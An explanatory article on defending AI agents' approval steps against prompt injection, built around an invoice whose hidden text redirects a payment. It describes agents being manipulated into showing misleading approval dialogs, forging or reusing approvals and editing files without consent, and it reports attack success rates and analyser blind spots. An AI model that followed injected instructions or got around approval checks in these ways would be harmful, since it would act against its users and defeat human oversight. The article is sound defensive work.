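# Protecting approval requests in AI agent workflows from prompt injection

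## How an approval step works and how hidden instructions attack it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model operates other software as well as producing text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "models using tools in a loop", as quoted in Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). A tool is any function that a developer has connected to the model, such as one that searches a mailbox, edits a file or starts a bank transfer. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and fills in its arguments, which for a transfer would include the payee, the account and the amount. The software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step.

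Many agents pause before a call that would be hard to undo and ask for approval. This approval request goes to a reviewer, usually a person but in some products a second model. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running.

The pause matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text its user did not write and treats it as instructions. The programmer Simon Willison identified this attack in 2022. Schneier and Raghavan trace it to the way language models take in text. The user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes), and nothing in the sequence marks which tokens carry authority. Delimiters around the untrusted text help little, since attackers can write delimiters too.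 Attackers also don't need to pick a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) notes that the same malicious email can be in a thousand inboxes and work on any agent that summarises one of them.

Hidden instructions are dangerous because an agent acts with its user's authority. An agent that pays invoices has access to its user's bank account, which the person who wrote the invoice does not. If the agent follows instructions in the invoice, the bank receives an ordinary request from a legitimate customer. Security engineers call this misuse of a program's authority on behalf of the wrong party the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy's deputy was a compiler with permission to write to a computer system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote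 it.

### One payment in five stages

Suppose a company's accounts agent reads an invoice from a supplier, Northfield Paper, and asks to pay EUR 4,800 to the supplier's account, which ends in 1207. The invoice file also contains text that a person looking at the page would not notice. The text is meant to redirect the money to an account ending in 9931. The company wants a reviewer to approve the payment before any money moves.

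In a well-protected design, the agent holds no bank credentials. It sends its tool call to a gateway, trusted software outside the agent's control. The gateway intercepts actions, requests approval and releases approved actions. The payment then goes through five stages.

1. Decide whether to ask. The gateway checks the proposed action against the company's rules, which may allow it, refuse it or send it to a reviewer.
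2. Record the action. The gateway writes a descriptor, the complete structured record of one action in a fixed standard form, with the tool, payee, account, amount and other details.
3. Show it. The reviewer reads an approval card, the display that sets out what will happen: EUR 4,800 to Northfield Paper, account ending 1207.
4. Collect the answer. The reviewer approves or refuses, and the gateway checks that the answer came from the reviewer.
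5. Run the action. The gateway releases that payment and no other.

The first two stages can happen in either order. Agent Step-Up, the reference gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built and tested, writes the descriptor before checking its rules. While the reviewer decides, the agent receives only an identifier for the pending request. It never handles the card or the data that the reviewer's phone signs.

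Many products have no separate gateway. The agent's own software writes the approval question, shows it in the agent's window and reads the reply, so an attacker who controls the agent has a chance to interfere at every stage.

### Four ways an approval fails

The first failure is a skipped request, where the money goes to 9931 without a reviewer's approval. Perhaps the rules classed the payment as harmless, or the software sent the money before requesting approval.

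An attacker can also alter the content of the request, so that the reviewer gives a real approval based on false information. For example, the reviewer reads "account ending 1207" and approves, but the payment goes to the account ending 9931.

With a forged answer, the agent or an impostor supplies the approval, and no reviewer responds. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 red-team study that Kodathala and colleagues discuss, describes a similar case. Two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email, but they tried to verify the owner by messaging an account that an attacker might have taken over, so a yes from that account would not have confirmed the owner's identity.

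In the last failure, the attacker misuses a genuine approval. The reviewer sees an accurate card for EUR 4,800 to account 1207 and approves it. The attacker then either runs it twice or substitutes account 9931 before the payment runs. To the bank, this can look identical to the altered request, but the remedy differs because an accurate card doesn't prevent a swap after the reviewer has read it.

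Researchers have demonstrated several of these failures in released products. In 2025 the security firm Checkmarx reported Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack it demonstrated on Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Injected text made the agent's approval dialog look harmless when approving it would run a harmful command. This was possible because the dialog had no trusted source for what it displayed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, Anthropic classed the reports as informational rather than as a vulnerability to fix, and Microsoft closed its case without a fix, saying the behaviour did not meet its criteria. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) interprets those replies as a sign that the field has no settled idea of what a trustworthy approval should guarantee. That seems fair, since a company can't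 easily classify an attack as violating a guarantee that nobody has defined.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July 2026) reported that six coding assistants would follow a harmless-looking file name in a downloaded project to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine, without first showing a prompt that accurately identified the file. Some of the six gave the developer no chance to refuse. Augment changed the file without asking. Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer changed it first and then showed a dialog offering to undo the edit.

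Amazon Web Services, Google and Cursor accepted the finding and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had not released fixes when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected it, arguing that a Claude Code user confirms at the start of a session that they trust the project's directory and then approves the edit, so a malicious link inside that directory was "outside our current threat model". Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. In its test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning text had identified the real target, but the approval prompt named only the harmless file.

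The history of the fix is also disputed. Recent versions of Claude Code do warn about the real target, and Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. But Wiz lists a later release, 2.1.42, as the affected version and does not reconcile the two accounts in its report. Wiz also names Google as one of the vendors that responded well, but Google owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*.

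Anthropic's argument has some merit as a claim about responsibility, since a user who vouches for a stranger's project has taken a risk. But it does not make the approval valid, because the developer agreed to an edit of one file and the software edited another. The developer's earlier trust in the directory does not change what the prompt displayed.

### What the defence trusts, and the test it has to pass

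Whether an approval can be relied on depends on what the attacker is assumed to control. Kodathala and colleagues treat everything within the agent's reach as untrusted: its memory and context, every tool it can call and every result it reads, the computer it runs on, any key stored there, and the chat window it shares with its user. They assume the attacker picks every tool call and every word of explanation, can retry and flood the reviewer with requests, and can act when no user is present. They trust the gateway, with its rules and credentials, and the reviewer's own device. Weng draws a similar boundary around a trusted mediator and its display channel, and also assumes the attacker knows the whole design, so security can't depend on keeping it secret.

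It is practical to assume that an attacker fully controls the agent, even though hidden text in one invoice will rarely give them that much control. A designer cannot predict how far an injection will get, and a gateway that withstands a wholly hostile agent will also withstand one that a document has partly misled, or one that contains a poisoned tool or a tampered model.

A reviewer may still approve a harmful action that the card shows accurately. Weng likewise promises that the display will be accurate, but not that anyone will understand it. If a fraudster had printed account 9931 on the invoice in plain view, the agent would have asked to pay that account, the card would have shown it, and only a reviewer who knew or looked up the supplier's real account would have noticed the fraud. Both designs also fail if the agent can escape its confinement and reach the bank without passing through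 the gateway.

Kodathala and colleagues propose a two-part test for everything inside the boundary. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

Both parts come from older security practice. A second login factor helps only if someone who steals the first cannot also get the second. If a user types a password and a one-time code into the same fake page, whoever runs the page gets both, so the two factors protect no better than one. The other part resembles a 2018 European payment rule on "dynamic linking", which requires the code that authenticates a remote payment to be tied to a specific amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

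Typing "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first part of the test, because the agent can write in that channel or pass along a yes from someone else. A one-time code can come from a separate device, but it isn't tied to account 1207, so an attacker can relay it to approve a payment to account 9931. Approving a whole session has the same weakness. A prompt on the reviewer's phone is much stronger, unless the agent wrote the text on it. In that case the agent can't click the button, but it controls the description the reviewer approves, which may not match the actual payment.

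Kodathala and colleagues list six things an attacker inside the agent must not be able to do. Three involve forging an answer: reading or reconstructing an accepted answer, computing one without the reviewer, and replying through a channel that the agent controls. The fourth is influencing the card, except through the details of the action itself or inside a region labelled as untrusted. The last two are using an answer to one action for a different action, and using the same answer twice or in another session.

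Their formal definition assumes an honest reviewer and any attacker with feasible computing power who controls everything the agent can reach. It requires a negligible probability that an action runs unless the reviewer has approved that action or a grant that covers it. In cryptography, "negligible" means too small to matter in practice. A grant is an approval that covers several future actions within stated limits. However, a strong answer doesn't help if the rules don't require one. If the company's rules let payments under EUR 5,000 through without review, the payment to 9931 would go out without anyone having forged or altered anything.

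### Why better-trained models do not remove the need

If models always ignored injected instructions, the approval step would only have to catch honest mistakes. Developers have made progress towards that. Anthropic reports that on a fixed benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases after 15 attempts. The Decoder reported that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to train its models. After that training, only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

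Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against an adaptive attacker, a program that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 31 of them. When Anthropic added probes that scan incoming material for injected instructions, the program still succeeded in 18. Anthropic describes this set-up as deliberately permissive, and most real attackers would know less about the target and would risk detection if they tried 200 times. But an attacker who sends the same doctored invoice to thousands of companies gets many attempts while trying each company only once, and needs only one payment to go through.

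Human testers can also miss many attacks. OpenAI tested human attackers and its automated attacker against the older GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, and the humans succeeded in 13% of them while the automated attacker succeeded in 84%. OpenAI also kept finding new kinds of attack as it scaled up the training, though more training then reduced those too.

A buyer cannot simply wait for a more capable model, either. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 41,824 attack runs across 19 models, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 scenarios, but against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7.

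Resistance that a model learns in one setting may also fail to carry over to others. In *TRACER* (2026), attacks sent as follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time against a model trained to resist them, but the same attacks succeeded 53% of the time when placed inside retrieved documents. Training on the right channels narrowed the gap considerably, but the paper still recommends keeping runtime safeguards. An accounts agent reads text from invoices, emails and supplier websites, and its developer would have to anticipate all of those channels in training. The gateway handles the resulting payment the same way whichever channel the instruction came through.

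## Recording the exact action that needs approval

When the accounts agent asks to pay Northfield Paper, the gateway receives a tool call and perhaps a justification, the agent's free-text explanation of what it wants to do and why. The gateway builds the descriptor from the call alone, as in Agent Step-Up by Kodathala and colleagues, so a false justification cannot change the record of the payment.

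The call needs checking too, because a compromised agent chose every value in it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to verify the rules that agents' calls must satisfy. The system intercepts each call before it reaches the tool, validates the arguments, and uses the business's own records for the facts its rules depend on. If a rule requires a customer's consent, the agent can't satisfy it by saying that the customer has agreed. For the invoice, the system would look up Northfield's account in the company's supplier list instead of relying on the agent's claim that the supplier has moved to 9931.

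### What the descriptor contains

Agent Step-Up uses closed schemas, each of which lists every argument a tool accepts and its type. The gateway refuses any call with an unlisted argument because neither the company's rules nor the approval card could interpret it, and the bank might treat it as a second account to pay. These problems would remain even if the gateway copied the argument into the descriptor so that the digest covered it. If a tool has no schema, the gateway always asks for approval and flags the tool on the card.

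A simplified descriptor for the invoice payment might look like this, with the account number shortened:

```json
{
  "tool": "bank_transfer",
  "effect": "pay",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Northfield Paper",
    "account": "...1207",
    "amount": "4800.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "targets": ["...1207"],
  "user": "accounts-team",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "session": "s-204",
  "claimed_origin": "user request",
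  "issued": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T09:40:00Z"
}
```

The effect is one of eight classes: read, write, delete, send, pay, run a program, use the network, or administer the system. The origin is only "claimed" because the agent supplies it, and the gateway can't verify that a user asked for the payment. The gateway should also write out defaults. If the bank defaults to euros when a call omits the currency, the descriptor should contain EUR. Otherwise, the same record could refer to a different currency after the bank changes its settings.

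The list of targets includes every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call. The invoice payment has only one target, but an email can have several. A compromised agent might send a report to the right person and blind-copy an attacker, and a record built from the "to" field alone would miss the attacker's address.

Amounts need a stricter rule, so Agent Step-Up allows at most one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together. Otherwise, an agent could put a large payment in one field and an offsetting negative amount in another, and a gateway that added them would calculate a total of almost nothing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Kodathala and colleagues also tested, has a single integer field for the amount, so a second figure can't cancel it.

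The gateway then rewrites each value in a standard form. It puts email addresses in lower case and converts domain names with non-Latin letters to a standard encoding. It reduces web addresses to their scheme, host, port and path. It rejects any web address that contains a user name, because the name can make one site's address look like another's.

The gateway does the most processing on file paths. It turns a relative path, such as "the settings file in this folder", into a full path from the top of the file system. It also follows symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files, to the final file. The descriptor then contains the real file's location, which both the card and the company's rules can use. The coding assistants in Wiz's GhostApproval report failed to show this location beforehand.

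Resolving a link requires access to the disk it is on, so Agent Step-Up resolves links only when the software that carries out the action runs on the gateway's own machine. An attacker may repoint a link after the gateway has resolved it, so the path needs another check when the action runs.

### Why two programs must produce identical bytes

The gateway computes a digest from the finished descriptor, and the reviewer's device later signs a value that includes it. Other programs may need to compute the same digest, for instance when an auditor checks a payment months later. But a hash function takes bytes, and JSON, the text format in the example above, can represent the same data as many different byte sequences. If two programs put the payee and amount in a different order, or one adds a space, their digests will not match.

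Agent Step-Up therefore converts the descriptor to canonical JSON first:

digest = SHA-256(canonical JSON(descriptor))

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The conversion follows RFC 8785, a 2020 specification by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. It is an informational document and not an official internet standard, but it gives precise rules. A program must remove the whitespace between elements, sort the field names in every object (including nested ones), leave lists in their original order, write each number in one prescribed way, and encode the result as UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The invoice's arguments become a single line:

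```json
{"account":"...1207","amount":"4800.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"Northfield Paper"}
```

The specification also forbids two fields with the same name in one object. Without that rule, a call could contain "account" twice, and the program that draws the card might show the first value while the program that pays uses the second.

Numbers cause more trouble than field names. Kodathala and colleagues found an example in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose approval protocol they rate as the strongest outside design they tested. The toolkit's digest covers the whole action, but the toolkit writes floating-point numbers (the usual computer format for decimals) as Python does, for example 4800.0 where RFC 8785 requires 4800. A verifier written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. Microsoft's project documents this difference.

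The mismatch fails closed, so the verifier rejects a genuine approval and the payment waits. Two different payments producing the same bytes would be much worse, because an approval for one would also fit the other. Numbers can cause that as well. RFC 8785 uses a number format that cannot represent every integer above about nine quadrillion, so two long account numbers that differ only in their last digit may round to the same value. The RFC requires programs to store numbers as strings if they don't fit the format, and it advises against floating-point formats for money. The example therefore puts both the account and the amount in quotation marks.

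Strings avoid the rounding but need rules of their own. RFC 8785 leaves the contents of a string unchanged, so "4800.00" and "4800.0" give different digests. Two versions of a name that look identical on screen can also give different digests if they use different underlying characters. The tool's schema has to specify which form to use, for example by requiring two decimal places. Software can also change a string by converting it to another type and back. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, "055" came back as "55" and a timestamp gained three zeros.

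### When the action is a shell command

A payment call has separate fields for the account and the amount, but coding agents often act through a shell, a program that runs lines of text as commands. Agent Step-Up stores such a command as a list, with the program's name first and then each argument as a separate item. This fixes where each argument begins and ends, so nothing can later reinterpret a stray space or punctuation mark as the start of another command.

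An exact record of a command may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes the same command in two software projects, to clear out old build files and recompile. In one project, the command deletes only the build folder. In the other, the project's build instructions make it delete the source code and its version history. A reviewer who sees only the text of the command can't tell the two cases apart.

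Weng tries to close this gap with a gateway (Weng calls it a mediator) that analyses commands without running them. It looks for six kinds of fact:

- connections to the network, and where they go
- running code that came from the network
- reading passwords or other credentials
- irreversible deletion
- gaining extra privileges
- writing outside the project's trusted folder

The analyser first strips out padding and decodes any encoded parts of the command, repeating this if it finds another layer of encoding. If the command runs a local script, the analyser reads the script and looks for the same facts there. It clears the script only if everything in it stays within a limited set of operations. If the script starts other programs or builds new code as it runs, the analyser either gives a specific warning or marks the script "uninspectable".

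The analyser also tracks where files came from during a session. When the agent writes a script, the analyser examines it immediately and reuses the verdict when the agent runs it. It treats programs that the agent has built locally as inspectable. It labels files downloaded from the network with their origin, and running one counts as running code from the network. This tracking is fairly coarse. If a build tool downloads packages from other developers, the analyser does not examine them, and it treats the result as trusted because the build tool is trusted.

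The analyser marks anything it can't explain, such as a compiled program of unknown origin, as uninspectable and sends it to the reviewer. No analyser can explain every program, which is why Weng's guarantee is relative to the analyser. The gateway may therefore report that it can't explain a command, but it must never present a consequential command as safe merely because it found nothing wrong.

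Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It contains the analyser, the code that writes out its findings for the reviewer, and a check that refuses any command other than the approved one. The design also relies on confinement that forces every action through the gateway and a protected channel for showing requests and collecting answers, but Weng assumed these parts instead of building them. The tests used a scripted stand-in instead of a live coding agent. The results therefore measure how well the analyser classifies commands, but not whether an agent could get around it.

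### Why the trust list drives both error rates

Weng ran the analyser on two public collections written by other people. GTFOBins catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands involving 478 programs. The analyser passed 10.0% of these commands without flagging them. The other collection, tldr-pages, gives examples of normal use. The analyser marked 87.0% of its 28,798 commands as uninspectable and recognised something consequential in others, so a reviewer would have received requests for 95.9% of the commands in total.

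Both figures depend on a trust list of programs whose commands can run without an approval request if the analyser finds no danger in them. All of the abuses that passed silently used a program on the list. The analyser judged 87.0% of normal commands uninspectable, including 83.4% of normal commands that it judged so only because their program was not on the list. A shorter list would let fewer abuses through but interrupt even more ordinary work.

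Better analysis can improve the trade-off somewhat. An earlier version of the prototype let through 15.0% of the abuses. Weng reduced this to 10.0% by extending it to detect more writes outside the project folder and more ways of reading credentials, and to inspect commands nested within other commands. Weng still concludes that a gateway that only reads commands can't avoid the trade-off, and that avoiding it would probably require monitoring programs more closely as they run.

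The failures counted in the 10.0% also vary widely in seriousness. Of the 133 commands that passed, 85 wrote to temporary folders and eight did harmless things such as creating a directory. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that could do damage only if a later step used them. The remaining 21 were real misses, including commands that could break out of a text editor and run other commands.

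The analyser caught 90.0% of the abuses, but it identified a specific danger in only 405 of them and marked the other 792 as uninspectable. That label went to about 60% of all abuses and 87% of normal commands, so it hardly helps a reviewer tell them apart. The comparison is rough because tldr-pages covers 6,503 tools, many of them obscure. Still, stopping about two-thirds of the caught abuses depended on a reviewer refusing a command that the gateway could not explain, and reviewers who see that label all day are likely to start approving such commands.

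Weng also reports that none of the 22 malicious cases written alongside the analyser passed silently, but advises readers to rely on the GTFOBins figure instead. An earlier version of the analyser also scored perfectly on its own test cases while missing common abuses.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite default, letting an unfamiliar command through unless its checker finds signs of danger. The checker breaks the command into its grammatical parts, resolves paths and symbolic links, and scores the program, the files involved and any known harmful patterns. It distinguishes reading a system file, which is often routine, from writing to one. Commands with low scores pass, those with high scores fail, and a language model judges those in between.

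CARE wrongly blocked 0.91% of harmless commands. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful commands it caught with the share of its blocks that were correct, was 85.64%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, these figures imply it missed about a quarter of the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues used different tests from Weng, so their results can't be used to rank the two systems, but CARE evidently prompts far fewer needless questions and misses attacks as a result. Liu and colleagues present it as a supplement to sandboxing and other system protections, not a replacement.

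### Running the command to see what it does

Another option is to run the command somewhere its effects can be undone. Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, takes a snapshot of an isolated container with no network access, runs the command inside it and records what happens. Caper then writes a short report of the files that changed, the credentials the command read, the connections it attempted and the output it produced. In one case, this reduced 165 KB of raw system activity to 3.4 KB. A language model reviews the report against the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the container as the command left it, so the effects in the report are the ones that persist. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

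Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request triggered a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task was paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command but a safe tool, so a system that read only the command could not tell the two apart. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked a necessary command in 1.0% of the harmless versions. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems.

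These results are strong on the cases that reading can't settle, but the method works only for effects that stay inside the container. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or reverse a bank transfer, so Caper cuts off the network and records attempted connections. A command can also set up something to run after the review ends. Caper instructs the reviewing model to look for this and not to treat a lack of visible damage as proof of safety.

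### When the action is a click

If the accounts agent pays through the bank's website instead of a payment tool, its action is a click on a button. The button's label is poor evidence of what the click will do, because whoever wrote the page chose the label. An attacker can also sometimes change what the agent reads there without changing what a person would see.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser that reads the action from the form around the button the agent is about to click. Before a click that could have lasting effects, trusted code in the browser finds the form and checks which site it will send data to. The code then goes through the fields that contain a value, including hidden ones. It records a value as the recipient if the field's name resembles "to", "iban" or "payee", or if the value contains an email address. It also finds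 amounts by field name and takes the file path from any upload. It records the button's label but never uses it to decide where the money is going.

In their main example, a user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page has a "Save draft" button, but its form contains hidden fields that send 5,000 to an attacker. The resulting descriptor lists "transfer" as the action, the attacker's address as the recipient and 5000 as the amount. "Save draft" appears only as the button's name. For the invoice, the descriptor would contain account 9931 even if the button read "Pay Northfield Paper".

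The system blocked every attack in the team's own tests, but the published algorithm can record an action incorrectly. It has one slot for the recipient, and each matching field overwrites the one before it, so if a form has two recipients, the record keeps only the last. Agent Step-Up's list of all targets would fix that. The algorithm also treats quantities as amounts. If a quantity field comes after the price, an order for one item at EUR 4,800 would be recorded as an amount of 1.

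Reading field names works well on a bank's genuine page, where an attacker may control some of the text but not the form. On a page the attacker wrote, the attacker also chose the field names, so an account number in a field with an unfamiliar name would not count as a recipient. The published rules also treat a click as consequential only if it is on a submit control or a button inside a form, so they would miss an ordinary button whose script sends the payment without using a form.

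A page can also change the form after the browser has read it. Irshad and colleagues therefore compare the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the values the reviewer approved, and stop the request if either has changed.

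## Showing the reviewer the action instead of the agent's account of it

The descriptor fixes what the payment is, but the reviewer judges it from a screen that some program has to display. Designers of digital signatures met this problem long before AI agents existed. A signature on an electronic contract covers the bytes of a file, but the signer reads what software displays from those bytes. If the software displays a different contract, the signature is still valid. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder Peter Landrock and its chief technology officer Torben Pedersen named the missing guarantee "what you see is what you sign" in 1998.

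Stronger cryptography can't guarantee that what you see is what you sign (WYSIWYS). Josang and Alfayyadh, in *Robust WYSIWYS*, point out that a signature also depends on the integrity of the computer running the signing software, which the signer may not control. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong" because people see only one possible representation of a document's bits, not the bits themselves. Somebody therefore has to decide how an approval card turns the descriptor into text, and even small decisions, such as how to print a blank character, can help an attacker.

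Banking devices and hardware wallets (small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys) use a trusted path, which lets a trusted component and a person communicate through a channel that other software can't alter. In the designs Weng describes, transaction details go directly from a secure chip to a screen, so malware on the customer's computer can't change them on the way.

The trusted screen also has to show enough for the reviewer to judge the action, and the reviewer has to read it. In 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after altering the wallet interface that its staff used to approve transfers. The staff also had hardware wallets, but Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) partly blames "blind signing", in which such a device doesn't display the full meaning of what it signs. Communications of the ACM's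 *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transfer without verifying the full details on the device. In both accounts, the signers relied on the altered interface.

### When the attacker writes the description

In a wallet, the untrusted software passes a fixed string of bytes to a trusted device, which can decode it into a payee and an amount fairly easily. Weng identifies two ways in which an agent's approval request differs. The agent under attack usually writes the description that the reviewer reads, so the attacker controls the information that a trusted screen is meant to protect. The action may also be a shell command or a network request, which takes much more analysis to explain than a transfer.

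Weng calls the property that an approval needs consent integrity. A system has it if four conditions hold whenever an agent causes a consequential action to run:

1. Trusted software outside the agent computes what the reviewer sees from the action itself, and not from anything the agent wrote about it.
2. The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or what the action will destroy, even if the agent has disguised them.
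3. The display and the answer travel over a trusted path, which the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. No other action can run under that approval.

In the invoice example, the first condition prevents the agent from writing "account ending 1207" on a card for a payment to 9931, and the third prevents it from covering an accurate card with a false one. The second condition is an ideal, so in practice the gateway labels any action it can't explain. Kodathala and colleagues add that different descriptors must produce different cards. If they didn't, the reviewer could be unable to tell which of two payments a card represents, even when trusted software drew it from the real action.

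Agent Step-Up's trusted path is weaker than a hardware wallet's in one respect. The gateway sends the card to the reviewer's phone as a web page, and the phone's signing component signs the approval without displaying it. An attacker who took over the page could show the reviewer one payment and obtain a signature for another. The agent can't do this because the gateway blocks it from that part of the process, but the reviewer still has to trust the page.

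### The invoice card and its rules

Suppose the hidden text in the invoice has worked. The agent asks to pay account 9931 and writes a justification that describes a routine payment to Northfield's usual account. In a layout adapted from Agent Step-Up, the gateway would produce a card like this:

```text
PAY "...9931"                              [bank_transfer]

Risk notes
  - First payment to "...9931"

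Effect
  Class:    pay
  Target:   "...9931"

Arguments (values exactly as the bank will receive them)
  arg.account:   "...9931"            [account]
  arg.amount:    "4800.00"            [amount]
  arg.currency:  "EUR"                [currency]
  arg.payee:     "Northfield Paper"   [text]

Request
  User: accounts-team    Agent: invoice-agent    Session: s-204
  Origin: user request (claimed by the agent, not verified)
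  Expires: 09:40 UTC

[+] Agent's justification (UNTRUSTED, may be false)

            [ Refuse ]          [ Approve ]
```

The example shortens the account number to fit the page. A real card should show it in full, because two accounts can end in the same four digits. Northfield's name still appears, since the agent put it in the call, but the title identifies the payment by the account that will receive the money.

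Most of the card's layout is meant to prevent a particular deception. The card shows each value in quotation marks with its type, because the yes-or-no value true and the word "true" would otherwise look identical, and a tool may treat them differently.

Some characters take up space without printing anything, so an agent can use them to push the harmful end of a value off the screen. Others change the display order of the surrounding text. Agent Step-Up prints only characters on an approved list. It shows anything else as a visible code with a warning and replaces a run of blanks with a count. In one example from Kodathala and colleagues, an agent hid a command behind 3,000 blank characters. The card reduced the blanks to a short marker and flagged the command.

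The gateway also shortens very long values. Since that could hide something too, the card adds a risk note and a control that opens the full text.

An agent may also be able to choose argument names, particularly for a tool without a schema. It could name one "Target" or "Verified by client", which the reviewer might mistake for one of the gateway's own labels. The card therefore keeps arguments in a separate section and puts "arg." before each name.

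The title lists all the descriptor's targets, so a blind-copied address appears beside the genuine recipient's. The gateway also checks whether each target is new to the user, and a risk note gives the number of recipients. The card flags any command that passes code directly to a program that will run it, such as a shell, because the reviewer can then tell little about the effect from the program's name.

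In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, payments to two different merchants can look the same to a reviewer even though the signed approval distinguishes them. The protocol's checks match a payee by a fixed identifier, but its sample card shows a name that the merchant chose. Kodathala and colleagues test Agent Step-Up for this problem by checking automatically that descriptors with different digests produce different cards. The test can't show that a person would notice the difference, which might be one letter in an email address.

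Few products follow these rules. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, which run an agent's loop and connect the agent to tools. Every runtime with structured arguments left the display to developers building on it. Only one runtime, OpenClaw, came with a card that escapes invisible characters and caps long values. The team relied on source code and documentation because it had no standard card to test the runtimes against.

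### Form prompts in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its elicitation feature lets the server that provides a tool ask the user a question during a task, and a developer might easily use it to ask for approval. The client, the application on the user's side, displays the question. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), each request includes a "message", free text explaining why the server needs an answer. In form mode, the client can show the message with a few fields to fill in, and the user accepts, declines or dismisses the request.

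Kodathala and colleagues ran the protocol's Python toolkit and found that it passes the message to the client unchanged, even when the message was 521 characters long and mostly blank characters. It also passed on text imitating trusted labels, while the tool paid a different account. In another test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both payments ran after the answer "accept".

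A client could fix part of this by escaping invisible characters before displaying the message. It still couldn't distinguish the two payments from the request alone, because nothing in the request identifies the action.

The Model Context Protocol specification forbids servers from asking for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials through a form. To request these, a server must use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it. It must also open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from seeing its contents. The specification recommends this mode for payment processing and other sensitive operations.

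This advice protects secrets better than it protects approvals. The specification defines sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions. A plain yes to "Pay Northfield Paper?" is arguably neither, so a server could ask that question in a form without clearly breaking the rule. URL mode would move the question out of the agent's window, but the server would still control what the page displays. The page would meet Weng's first condition only if trusted code built it from the descriptor. An "accept" in URL mode also doesn't approve the payment, because it means only that the user agreed to begin the interaction.

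### The Agent Step-Up experiment

Kodathala and colleagues ran their gateway in nine modes, seven of which leave out part of the approval, to find out what each part contributes.

| Mode | What the reviewer sees and does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | Every protection |
| Chat reply | Answers a question in the agent's own chat | An answer the agent can't produce |
| Agent-written card | Approves on a separate device, reading the agent's description | A card made from the action |
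| Session approval | Approves a whole run or session on a separate device | A link to one action, and single use |
| One-time code | Supplies a code | A link to the action, and a signature that others can check |
| Payee and amount only | Signs after seeing only those two details | The action's other details |
| Card on the agent's computer | Confirms an accurate card there | Protection if that computer is compromised, and a signature |
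| Agent Step-Up | Signs on a phone after reading the full card | Nothing |
| Agent Step-Up without the justification | The same, with the agent's text removed | Nothing |

No people took part. The team wrote five simulated reviewers, each following a fixed rule:

- The exact reviewer compares the whole card with the card that the user's task should produce.
- The perceptual reviewer reads only the prominent fields and sometimes misses a change. It has a 20% chance of missing a changed name before the @ in an email address, and a 5% chance of missing a plainly different host.
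- The careless reviewer approves 30% of requests without reading them.
- The fatigued reviewer becomes more likely to approve as requests accumulate.
- The trusting reviewer believes the agent's text whenever it is visible.

All of these probabilities are assumptions.

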